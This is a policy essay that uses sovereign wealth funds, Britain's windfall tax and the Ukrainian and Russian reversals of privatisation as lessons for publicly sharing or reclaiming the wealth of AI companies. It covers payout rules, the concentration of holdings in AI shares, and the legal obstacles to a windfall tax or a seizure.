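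Four rules determine how a fund of this kind works:

- what the government must pay in
- what the managers may buy
- how much the government may take out each year, which is the payout rule
- who can change these rules, and how difficult that is

### Norway

Norway's first oil field was discovered in 1969. In 1983 a committee under Hermod Skånland, a former governor of the central bank, proposed that the state put its oil revenue into a fund and spend only the return after inflation. In 1990, parliament passed a law to create the fund, according to *The history* by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of the central bank that manages the money.

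For its first six years, Norway's oil fund existed only as an entry in the accounts. The government paid in its oil revenue and took all of it back to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget, as the Centre for Public Impact explains. It made the first net deposit, just under 2 billion kroner, in 1996, after the public finances had improved. A government that runs large deficits, as the United States does, could likewise create a fund by law and save nothing.

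The Norwegian state must pay its entire net cash flow from oil and gas into its public fund, and only a vote of parliament can release money from the fund, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. A minister therefore cannot spend oil money before it gets there.

Norway's fund invests only abroad because, according to NBIM, spending the money at home would overheat the economy. Wages, prices and the exchange rate would rise, and exporters outside the oil industry would lose customers, which economists call Dutch disease. The rule also has a political benefit, because Norwegian companies cannot ask the fund for investment and ministers cannot use it to rescue a shipyard. The fund tracks a broad index that the finance ministry chooses, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, and may not invest in private equity.

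Since 2001, a guideline has limited withdrawals from Norway's fund over time to the expected real return, which the government first put at 4 percent a year. The government can take out more in a recession and less in a boom. In February 2017 it proposed lowering the figure to 3 percent, and the Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2017) announced on the same day that it wanted to raise the proportion of shares in the fund to 70 percent. NHH's *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule* (2025) explains that falling interest rates had made 4 percent look too optimistic. The cut was easier because the government was already spending only about 3 percent.

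The fund's real return after costs has averaged 4.51 percent a year since 1998, according to NBIM's *The investments* (2026). The Norwegian government used 2.6 percent of the fund in 2025 and planned to use 2.7 percent in 2026, according to *The Revised National Budget* (2026). Withdrawals of this size pay for about a quarter of public spending.

By June 2026 the state had paid 6,285 billion kroner into the fund and withdrawn 687 billion, while the investments had earned 15,210 billion. Withdrawals look small next to a yearly transfer of almost 580 billion because the state counts only the net flow. In most years oil revenue has more than covered the transfer, so the fund has rarely had to sell assets to pay for the budget. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or roughly $2.4 trillion, at the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026).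 Zuckerman's slightly earlier figure comes to more than $390,000 for each citizen.

Norway's fund has little legal protection. Its rules are not in the constitution, so parliament could change them by an ordinary vote. In 2025 parliament ordered a review of the fund's ethical guidelines and suspended the exclusion of companies in the meantime (Skjeseth (2026), *Norway $2.3 trillion fund posts best quarter since 2020*). The review committee reported on 15 October 2026.

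Politics probably protected the fund more than law did. No Norwegian party has held a majority alone since 1961, so a government that wanted to raid the fund would usually need its rivals' votes. NBIM publishes every shareholding. Each budget states what percentage of the fund the government will use, so voters can see when it breaks the guideline. Norway was also a prosperous democracy with competent officials before it found oil, which another country cannot copy by passing a law.

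### Norway's AI shares

The index rule has made Norway one of the largest owners of AI-related companies without anyone deciding that it should be. NBIM's *Press conference 12 August* (2026) lists the fund's largest holdings at the end of June. They included stakes in seven makers of chips and chipmaking machines, worth 1,699 billion kroner in total, of which Nvidia accounted for 612 billion. Stakes in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were worth another 1,330 billion. Together these 11 holdings made up 13 percent of the fund and were worth more than $300 billion.

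That is over twice the value of a 5 percent stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Norway has fewer than 6 million people. The companies Norway has invested in also do a great deal besides AI, so the comparison somewhat overstates its stake in AI. But it shows that a country with no leading laboratory can own a significant part of the industry if it has money to invest and starts early. The ban on private equity did, however, keep the fund from buying into Anthropic before the flotation, when Amazon was making its ninefold gain.

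A fall in AI shares would now hurt the Norwegian budget. NBIM has modelled an "AI correction" in which spending on data centres fails to raise productivity. In that scenario, shares fall by 53 percent, bonds rise by 10 percent and the whole fund loses 35 percent, according to Ground News' *Norway's $2.2T Sovereign Fund Models 'AI Correction' Crashing Nvidia, Broadcom*. DW quotes a loss of 18 percent, which probably comes from an earlier version of the test.

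If the fund lost 35 percent, a government that kept withdrawing the same percentage would have to replace about 9 percent of its spending. The guideline lets it spread the adjustment over several years. That works if prices recover soon, but Nicolai Tangen, who runs NBIM, is less sure it would work in a long slump. In Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*, he calls a lost decade "the ultimate test of the fund model" because tax revenue would probably fall while benefit spending rose.

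### Alaska

In 1969 Alaska received $900 million for oil leases at Prudhoe Bay, and the legislature spent it within a few years. Many residents thought it had wasted the money. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, and some related income, into the Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend what the fund earns but not the principal. Changing this rule takes a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

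Alaska's governor, Jay Hammond, wanted the state's fund to pay each resident a yearly dividend so that ordinary people would have a reason to defend it. The legislature's first plan paid long-standing residents more than newcomers, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in June 1982, so everyone got the same $1,000 that year. After that, a formula in ordinary law set the dividend at roughly half of the fund's average yearly income over the previous five years.

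Hammond's idea worked for more than three decades. In 1999 politicians asked voters whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 percent said no. But after oil prices collapsed in 2014, the state had a deficit of billions of dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature has to approve the dividend each year whatever the formula says, so the Alaska Supreme Court ruled the following year that the veto was legal.

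A 2018 Alaska law limits total yearly withdrawals from the fund to 5 percent of its average value over five years (5.25 percent until mid-2021). The law does not divide that money between dividends and public services, so legislators argue over the split every year. In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 a person, and the legislature approved $1,000, the smallest dividend ever after inflation (KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025)). The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including a $200 energy payment (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)).

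Alaska's 2025 dividend cost $685 million, less than 1 percent of an $83 billion fund, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund also paid for 50 to 60 percent of the state's operations. The newspaper noted that dividends since 2020 had been larger in election years, and the 2026 payment fits that pattern.

Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, and cutting its fund's dividend let it avoid bringing one back. The 2016 cut cost a family of four about $4,100, whether it earned $20,000 or $2 million. The fund's capital was safe, but the equal dividend depended on a yearly vote. The opposite happened in Bolivia, where the state took the people's shares but raised their pension.

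### What the dividend did to work and poverty

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend made Alaskans work less. Nearly every Alaskan received it, so they had no comparison group within the state. They built one by combining data from other states, weighted to match Alaska's employment before 1982, and compared Alaska with it after that.

The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17 percent. Some people probably chose to work less, but residents also spent their dividends locally, which created jobs in shops and services. This evidence suggests that payments of $1,000 or $2,000 a year don't reduce overall employment, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a payment they could live on.

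The dividend's effect on poverty was larger. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the poverty line, in a state of about 740,000. Berman later found that it cut poverty among rural Alaska Natives from about 28 percent to about 22 percent. In Anchorage, police recorded 14 percent more substance-abuse incidents on the day after the payment, but property crime fell 8 percent over the following weeks.

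### Four funds that failed

Alberta created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the year of Alaska's amendment, and was meant to deposit 30 percent of its oil and gas revenue in it. But an ordinary provincial law set that percentage. The government cut it to 15 percent in 1983 and stopped regular payments in 1987, after oil prices had crashed. It also spent the fund's investment income, so inflation reduced the value of what was left. The fund held about C$12.7 billion in 1987 and C$18.7 billion in early 2022, a drop of about a third after inflation.

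The contribution rule failed because any government with a majority could change it. Alaska faced the same fall in oil prices but had to keep contributing. The comparison is imperfect because Alaska had more oil per person, which made saving easier.

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, saved its phosphate royalties in a trust that held more than A$1 billion around 1990. Nauru paid in plenty of money but had no effective limits on what it bought or borrowed. The trust owned hotels and a 52-storey office tower in Melbourne, and the government financed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks in 1993. The government also borrowed against the trust's property to cover budget deficits. In 2004 it could not repay and lost the tower and other buildings.

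Pledging assets for a loan is a way to spend them without appearing to withdraw anything, which is why the law on Alaska Native shares bans it. Nauru started a new trust in 2015 with money from Australia and other donors, who help govern it. Nauru's government cannot draw on the trust before 2033.

On paper, Chad's rules were stricter than Norway's. The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline on condition that Chad pass a law on how to use the oil revenue, which it did in 1999. The law reserved 10 percent of the direct revenue for future generations and 72 percent for areas such as health and schools. A committee that included members from outside the government had to approve spending, and the money passed through an account in London. The oil began to flow in 2003. At the end of 2005, when the government faced rebels and was short of cash, parliament abolished the fund for future generations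 and allowed spending on security.

The World Bank suspended its loans to Chad and froze the account, and the two sides reached a compromise in 2006. Two years later, with oil prices high, Chad repaid the Bank early and the arrangement ended. The Bank had the most leverage before the pipeline was built, because Chad no longer needed the Bank's money once the oil was flowing. AI companies could escape early promises in the same way if those promises depend on a partner they later stop needing.

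Malaysia's 1MDB, founded in 2009, borrowed money rather than investing a surplus. Goldman Sachs raised $6.5 billion for it by selling bonds in 2012 and 2013. Prime Minister Najib Razak was also finance minister, chaired the fund's board of advisers, and had to approve its important decisions in writing. American prosecutors estimated that people connected with the fund stole more than $4.5 billion, part of which paid for a yacht, paintings and a Hollywood film. About $680 million reached Najib's own bank accounts.

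Any rules on buying and withdrawing were useless because the person in charge of enforcing them was among those taking the money. The government kept the auditor-general's report secret until after voters removed Najib's coalition in 2018. Courts later convicted him.

### How much to take out

Suppose a fund earns a real return *r* each year and pays out a fraction *p* of its value. After *t* years its value, as a multiple of the starting value, is

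(1 + *r* − *p*)^*t*.

The table applies this to a fund that starts with $100 billion and earns 4 percent a year after inflation.

| Yearly payout | Fund after 30 years | Payment in year 1 | Payment in year 30 | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $135bn | $3.0bn | $4.0bn | $104bn |
| 5% | $74bn | $5.0bn | $3.7bn | $130bn |
| 8% | $29bn | $8.0bn | $2.4bn | $141bn |

The 8 percent rule pays the most in total over the 30 years, so it would appeal to people who are already old. But its yearly payment is lower than the 5 percent rule's from year 17 and lower than the 3 percent rule's from year 21.

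Alaska's 5 percent limit, which Sanders's bill would also use, is therefore safe only if the fund earns at least 5 percent after inflation. Norway's fund has earned a little less than that over 28 years that included a boom in technology shares.

A percentage payout can shrink a fund but never quite empty it, whereas a fixed sum can empty it because the government keeps taking the same amount after prices fall. Suppose the $100 billion fund pays $5 billion every year instead of 5 percent. At a steady 4 percent return, it lasts 41 years. If it first loses 35 percent, as in NBIM's AI test, and then earns 4 percent a year, it runs out in the nineteenth year. Politicians prefer to promise fixed sums, and voters prefer to receive them, so a fund needs a rule that reduces payments after a crash. Basing payments on the fund's average value over five years, as Alaska does, makes the reduction gradual.

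A public fund that only maintains its purchasing power may not be enough to prevent lock-in. Suppose the fund and the largest private fortunes both earn 9 percent a year. The fund pays out 5 percent and grows by 4 percent, while the private owners spend 1 percent and grow their fortunes by 8 percent. After 30 years the fund is more than three times as large, but it has shrunk by two-thirds relative to the private fortunes. To keep up through returns alone, it could pay out no more than 1 percent a year, which would leave very little for the people who need the money now. New contributions or taxes on the private fortunes could also close the gap.

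### How far the oil comparison goes

Norway claimed its seabed in the 1960s, before anyone knew what was under it, and then licensed companies to drill and taxed their profits heavily. It did not have to take the oil from anyone, whereas AI companies already have private owners.

Norway's oil revenue also arrived as cash over several decades, so the country could buy shares in thousands of companies at many different prices. Each year it exchanged some of its oil, a risky asset, for a mix of foreign assets. An AI fund would receive a large block of shares in a few companies, possibly on a single day. The ten largest holdings in Norway's fund make up 20 percent of it, which already worries its managers, while the ten largest in an American AI fund might make up nearly all of it.

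Those shares would provide little cash. In 2025 Norway's fund collected 443 billion kroner in dividends, interest and rent, about 2.1 percent of its value and less than the government spent from it. Cameron calls a 5 percent payout an order of magnitude larger than technology companies' usual cash yield, which suggests a yield of about 0.5 percent. If the shares were worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, they would yield $35 billion a year, or roughly $100 for each American instead of the $1,000 that a 5 percent payout would provide. Companies could pay higher dividends, but would then have less to invest in growth.

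An AI fund therefore has to decide whether and when to sell, a question Norway rarely faces. Suppose it receives AI shares worth $100 billion and must sell a tenth of the original shares each year, investing the proceeds in a world index. If prices do not change, after two years it has $80 billion in AI shares and $20 billion in the index.

- If the AI shares then lose 90 percent of their value, the fund has $28 billion. It would have had $10 billion if it had sold nothing.
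- If they rise tenfold, it has $820 billion instead of $1,000 billion.

Selling early gives up about a fifth of the gain in the good case and nearly triples what remains in the bad one. A legislature could write the schedule into law so that officials do not choose when to sell. If officials did choose, the companies would press them not to sell, and well-connected buyers would press them to sell cheaply.

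There is a good argument for selling AI shares more slowly than Norway's example suggests. Norway already depends on oil for much of its public revenue, so owning oil companies would add to that risk, and in 2019 it decided to sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas. A government that depends on taxes from wages is in the opposite position, because AI shares insure it against losing that revenue. A fund that sold them all to buy supermarkets and property companies would lose much of that protection.

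The government could keep the insurance without depending on two or three laboratories by exchanging part of its holding in OpenAI or Anthropic for shares in a wider set of AI-related companies, including chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan. This would protect the fund if one laboratory lost to another or if the profits went to suppliers, though a general fall in AI shares would still reduce its value. Buying foreign shares would also weaken the link between the fund's income and the success of the companies the government regulates.

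### Public ownership without broad sharing

Several Gulf governments already own shares in AI companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. These funds bought shares before the public could, which Norway's rules did not allow its own fund to do.

Gulf citizens benefit from state wealth through public jobs, subsidised housing and free health care, but the rulers decide how much to share and with whom. Most people who live in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are foreign workers, who have no claim on the funds. Abu Dhabi's largest fund publishes broad ranges for its investments but no full list of its holdings, and no elected parliament sets its payout. If AI shares rise enormously, the gains could make the ruling families richer and less dependent on everyone else, even though the state officially owns the shares.

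## Taking wealth back after ownership has concentrated

If none of these arrangements exists when AI fortunes are made, a later government can still impose a one-off tax on gains it thinks the owners should not have made, or take their companies and resell them. Britain taxed its privatised utilities in 1997, and Ukraine repossessed and resold its largest steelworks in 2005. Russia has seized far more property than either country, but little of it seems to have reached ordinary Russians.

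### Britain's windfall tax

Between 1984 and 1996, Conservative governments sold the companies that ran Britain's telephones, gas, water and electricity. The public later criticised the companies for cutting staff and letting service decline while paying large dividends and giving their chiefs huge pay rises, as Oil & Gas Journal's *UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan* reported. Labour promised a windfall tax on them in its 1997 manifesto, won the election in May and announced the details on 2 July.

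The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* contains a formula for how far the state had undersold each company:

- Take the company's average yearly profit over its first four full financial years after flotation, or a shorter period if the state sold it late.
- Multiply that by nine to estimate what the company had really been worth.
- Subtract what all its shares cost at the flotation price.

The remainder is the windfall, and section 1 of the Act sets the tax at 23 percent of it.

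Suppose a company was floated for £1 billion and made an average profit of £180 million a year over the next four years. Nine times that profit is £1.62 billion, so the windfall is £620 million and the tax, at 23%, is £142.6 million. If Parliament had chosen a multiple of twelve instead of nine, the company would have owed £266.8 million.

Each extra £1 of profit during the four years added about 52 pence to the bill. The tax therefore worked like a 52 percent tax on early profits above a threshold of one-ninth of the flotation value per year. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 2013, when it let an American power company, which part-owned a British utility, deduct the tax from its American tax bill.

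The companies could do little to avoid the tax. Their early profits were already in their published accounts, and the Act applied to companies in existence on 2 July 1997, the day of the announcement. They could not move their pipes and cables abroad, and regulators limited many of their prices, so the companies could not easily pass the cost on to customers.

The government expected to raise £5.2 billion, including £2.1 billion from electricity companies and £1.65 billion from water companies. BT, the telephone company, had talked of going to court but paid £510 million. The companies paid in two instalments. The money went to a programme to help people move from welfare into work, according to FX Empire's *What is a windfall tax and when has Britain used it?*

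Ministers told the House of Lords that the companies could pay the tax without any effect on prices, investment or service, and that the chancellor believed it would not affect jobs either (Hansard (1997)). Economics Observatory's *Levies on energy profits* cites two later studies, one that found no abnormal returns to justify the tax and another that found that employment fell afterwards. But the companies had been cutting staff for years, so the tax may not have caused much of that fall.

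The tax also missed many of the people who had gained most. Chennells notes in *The windfall tax* that it fell on the companies, while the windfalls had gone to their past shareholders. Someone who bought the example company's shares at £2 and sold them at £4 before 1997 kept the whole gain, while the person who paid £4 bore about 29 pence a share of the tax.

Chennells thought a one-off tax on past profits should do little economic damage if people believed it was one-off. Britain kept its word to the utilities for about a quarter of a century, but it has been less reliable with oil companies. In early 2022, Adam (2022) pointed out in *Is it time for a windfall tax?* that Labour, then in opposition, had not ruled out taxing North Sea producers the following year as well. The Conservative government introduced its own temporary levy that May, at 25 percent until the end of 2025. By late 2024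 the rate had risen to 38 percent and the levy had been extended to 2030.

### Why Kryvorizhstal stayed an exception

In 2004 the Ukrainian government sold Kryvorizhstal, the country's largest steel mill, for about $800 million to Rinat Akhmetov and Viktor Pinchuk, two of Ukraine's richest businessmen. Pinchuk was the son-in-law of President Leonid Kuchma. Euromoney's *Ukraine* lists three higher bids, including $1.5 billion from US Steel. The tender's conditions favoured companies that already made coke in Ukraine.

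That winter, the Orange Revolution, a wave of mass protests over a rigged presidential election, brought Viktor Yushchenko to power. His government annulled the sale in June 2005 and held a new auction in October, which two national television channels broadcast live. A rival group led by Arcelor pushed the bidding up by more than $1 billion, and Mittal Steel bought 93 percent of the company for $4.8 billion, six times the earlier price. Yushchenko said this was 20 percent more than the proceeds of all the country's earlier privatisations, according to Dawn's *Mittal Steel buys Ukraine giant* (2005).

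The state gained $4 billion after refunding the first buyers. A British-style charge of 23 percent on the difference in price would have raised only $920 million and left the mill with Akhmetov and Pinchuk. However, only part of the price difference was due to the rigged sale. The best rejected bid was only $700 million above the winning one, and by late 2005 the world's largest steelmakers were competing to buy each other's plants.

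Guriev and Rachinsky (2006), in *The Evolution of Personal Wealth in the Former Soviet Union*, credit the high price and the open auction with winning public support for the new owner's property rights. Yet Ukraine did not take back and resell other companies on a similar scale. Kryvorizhstal was an unusually easy case because anyone could see that the original sale had rejected higher bids and that one of the buyers was the president's son-in-law. Few other sales had left such clear evidence.

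The government also frightened other owners. RFE/RL reported in February 2005 that the prime minister, Yulia Tymoshenko, planned to review thousands of privatisations. Yushchenko wanted a much shorter list, and the two never agreed on one. He dismissed her in September, before the auction. Economic growth fell from 12 percent in 2004 to about 3 percent in 2005. Weaker steel exports explain part of the fall, and uncertainty about who would keep their property probably contributed too.

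The courts reversed themselves so often that they looked as if they were following the politicians. One court ruled in August 2004 that the original sale was legal, and another reversed that in February 2005. A third decision in April favoured the first buyers, according to SteelOrbis' *Court returns Kryvorizhstal to owners* (2005), but six weeks later the sale was void. Eight years after the resale, a Ukrainian court reopened the first buyers' challenge, according to The Moscow Times' *Nationalization Challenge Renewed in Court* (2013).

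Akhmetov and Pinchuk had also kept most of their other companies. In July 2005 a court ordered Pinchuk to give up a controlling stake in a ferroalloy plant that his group had bought for $81 million, but the state never resold the stake. Akhmetov entered parliament in 2006 with the Party of Regions, whose leader became prime minister that summer.

### Yukos and the pact with Putin

In July 2000 Vladimir Putin met Russia's leading tycoons and offered to leave the privatisations of the 1990s alone if they paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him. Guriev and Rachinsky cite a poll taken a week later in which 57 percent of Russians knew about the offer.

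Mikhail Khodorkovsky broke the pact in 2003 by publicly criticising corruption in Putin's administration and supporting opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and the tax authorities then billed his oil company, Yukos, for billions of dollars. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production unit to recover the money. A previously unknown company made the only offer and paid about $9.4 billion. Within days that company was bought by the state oil company Rosneft, whose chairman, Igor Sechin, was a senior aide to Putin.

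Khodorkovsky had acquired Yukos through loans for shares, so many Russians saw little injustice in his losing it. In a 2003 poll that Guriev and Rachinsky cite, 88 percent thought all large fortunes had illegal origins, and 77 percent wanted to revise privatisation at least in part. But Rosneft's managers and officials gained control of the oil, and citizens received no shares or dividend.

The other tycoons learned to give money to the Kremlin's projects and the ruling party. A private firm had offered to renovate the Konstantinovsky Palace in St Petersburg for $56 million, but the Kremlin ran the project itself for about $300 million and paid for it with nominally voluntary donations of $10 million from individual tycoons. The ruling party raised $150 million from them in 2003, roughly ten times as much as the pro-business opposition did. Guriev and Rachinsky concluded that the Yukos affair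 had moved bargaining power from the tycoons to the bureaucrats, who were as corrupt as before.

An international tribunal in The Hague ruled in 2014 that Russia had used the tax claims to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded $50 billion to the former majority owners, who had first obtained the company in a rigged auction. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in October 2025. Russia has not paid, and any payment would come from Russian taxpayers.

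### Russian seizures since 2022

The Yukos case was formally about tax, and Putin repeatedly promised not to reverse privatisation. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, prosecutors have dropped that restraint, asking courts to annul sales from the 1990s in some cases and accusing the owner of corruption in others. Re: Russia's *Military Redistribution* (2025) explains that the first wave of seizures arose from the departure of Western companies and the needs of the arms industry, and that the state later began selling seized assets to support its budget.

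The Moscow law firm NSP counted 1.1 trillion rubles of assets seized in anti-corruption cases in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026). The Moscow Times' Russian service reported that NSP counted another 980 billion between January and August 2026. The Ukrainian news site h.ua puts the total at more than 7 trillion rubles, or about $84 billion, from hundreds of companies. It also reports that seized assets made up 40 percent of the value of all Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2026, up from 7 percent in 2024.

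The largest case concerns Vadim Moshkovich, who founded the farming company Ros Agro. Prosecutors said he had broken a ban on combining public office with business. In May 2026 a court ordered the seizure of his family's 49 percent stake, and the Interior Ministry valued the assets it took from him at 550 billion rubles (The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026)). If NSP counted those assets in full, they make up more than half of its total for the first eight months of the year.

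Russia usually offers seized assets at nominally open auctions, but according to h.ua, more than 90 percent go to state corporations or old friends of Putin. The outlet is Ukrainian and not a neutral source, but individual cases are consistent with its claim. The Moscow Times' *Russia Hands Control of Nationalized Warehouse Owner to State Company* (2026) describes one transfer, and the Russian business of the packaging maker Aptar went to a firm run by a nephew of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya.

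The pact of 2000 protected owners who obeyed. NV's *No one is safe* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found loyalty was no longer enough to protect them. Some of the richest Russians have voluntarily given hundreds of billions of rubles to the state budget, apparently hoping to keep the rest of their wealth.

Guriev and Rachinsky described how seizures of wealth could continue. When a few people own most of the wealth, the public supports taking it from them. If political institutions are weak, officials and their friends collect the property and become the new rich. The public sees their ownership as no more legitimate than the last group's, so it remains ready to support another seizure, and inequality can stay high throughout.

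### What people wanted instead

In autumn 2006, interviewers asked 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries what should happen to most privatised companies. *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2007) lists the four possible answers. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for each.

| Answer | Chosen by | Rough equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
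| The state should take them back and keep them | 29% | Rosneft and Yukos |
| The state should take them back and resell them more openly | 17% | Kryvorizhstal |
| Owners should keep them if they pay what the assets are worth | 35% | Britain's windfall tax |
| Nothing should change | 19% | Most of the region |

Four-fifths of respondents wanted some correction, but seven in ten chose an answer that left companies in private hands. The most popular answer was for owners to pay money. It was also the vaguest, because the question left out who would value the assets.

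*Who Wants To Revise Privatization?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2009) examines who chose the two survey answers that would take companies from their owners. The share of respondents choosing them ranged from 25 percent in the Czech Republic to 68 percent in Azerbaijan, and was a majority in 11 countries. People who had sold possessions or cut back on food between 1989 and 2006 were more likely to choose them, while homeowners and people who had become richer were less likely. After accounting for other differences between people, entrepreneurs were about 5 percentage points less likely than others to choose them, and managers and professionals about 4 points less likely.

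That gap depended on the country's government. Entrepreneurs and professionals were much less likely than everyone else to want the companies taken back where government was clean and democratic, but about as likely where it was corrupt or undemocratic. Denisova and colleagues suggest that good institutions let people with useful skills keep what they earn, which gives them a reason to defend the system. AI could weaken that reason, even in a well-governed country, if it made their skills less valuable.

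Resentment of this kind can last a long time. Denisova (2016), in *Institutions and the support for market reforms*, cites research linking opposition to privatisation in modern Russia with conflicts over land reform in the Russian Empire a century earlier.

### Making the new ownership legitimate

Guriev and Rachinsky weighed several ways out of the cycle:

- **Sale to a foreign investor.** A tycoon could sell a large stake to a reputable foreign company, which the state would find harder to expropriate. Selling early meant a low price, while waiting for a better one increased the risk of losing everything.
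- **Fines and promises.** General Park Chung-hee, who seized power in South Korea in 1961, made leading businessmen promise to give up large parts of their wealth. The founder of Samsung, who supposedly held 19 percent of the country's wealth, paid fines. But no business group lost a serious part of its fortune, and Park later gave the successful exporters cheap loans.
- **Open resale.** The state could take companies back and auction them to the highest bidder, as Ukraine did.
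- **Sale to many small owners.** A public share offering would give the middle class a stake. Ordinary buyers would gain from the usual discount on such shares, but they could lose that gain if nobody stopped managers from stealing.

They thought the government's commitment to transparent rules mattered more than whether it chose an auction or a public offering. Another rigged sale would only create new owners for a later government to expropriate. Their evidence about Korea is also a warning. The owners prospered, but the general went on to cancel presidential elections.

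In *Ownership without legitimacy?*, the economist Rostislav Kapelyushnikov (2008) reviewed proposals for legitimising Russian privatisation and was sceptical of sweeping remedies. He argued that widespread doubts about large fortunes did not prevent a country from developing, and he expected those doubts to fade as large owners gradually began to deal fairly with everyone else. Events since 2022 suggest that he underestimated the danger that officials would use those doubts before they faded.

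### What it would take with AI companies

Britain's formula depends on the state having sold a company for too little, and the state has never owned the AI companies. If a legislature used Anthropic's flotation price of $83 a share in place of a state sale price, the company would owe nothing until its average yearly profit exceeded about $124 billion. The threshold is that high because AI investors have already paid for enormous future profits, whereas buyers in 1990 got utilities at a few times their profits.

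A charge on early investors' gains would be more practical. Amazon paid about $18 billion for shares worth $161 billion at the offer price, so 23 percent of its gain would be about $33 billion. Unlike a tax on the company, this charge would not fall on a pension fund that bought in November 2026. The legislature would have to act before the early holders sold, and choose a valuation date no later than the announcement, as Britain did. It is unclear whether the US Constitution allows Congress to tax gains on unsold shares, a question the Supreme Court avoided in 2024.

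A one-time charge would not undo lock-in for long if the gap in returns persisted. Suppose a group loses 23 percent of its wealth, and its wealth then grows by 8 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 percent. Ignoring what others do with the proceeds, the group regains its old relative position in a little over nine years. A government could repeat the charge, but investors would then come to expect it.

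An owner who moves away after a tax's valuation date still owes the tax, but people can leave first if the government announces it long in advance. Several billionaires reportedly cut their ties with California before 1 January 2026, the date that a proposed one-time wealth tax there would have used to decide who was a resident. The Institute for Government warns that even a retrospective tax can lead international firms to take later business elsewhere. A utility could not move its business this way, but an AI company could train its next model abroad if it found enough chips, electricity and willing staff there.

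Taking back an AI company would be much harder than taking back a steelworks was, because an AI company depends more on staff who can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A government that seized an AI laboratory could get its existing models but lose the people needed to build new ones.

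An open resale would also need buyers. Half of Anthropic was worth about $556 billion at the offer price, six times what its flotation raised. Most of the few companies that could bid for that much at once are ones whose power the policy would be meant to limit, so the government would probably have to sell to the public in stages over several years. It would need to limit how much any one buyer could hold and let losing bidders challenge the sale before a judge whom the government could not dismiss.

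American courts could provide that protection, but they would also protect existing owners. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. But federal law generally stops judges from blocking a tax before the government collects it, so a government that taxed AI owners would probably have the money while lawsuits continued.
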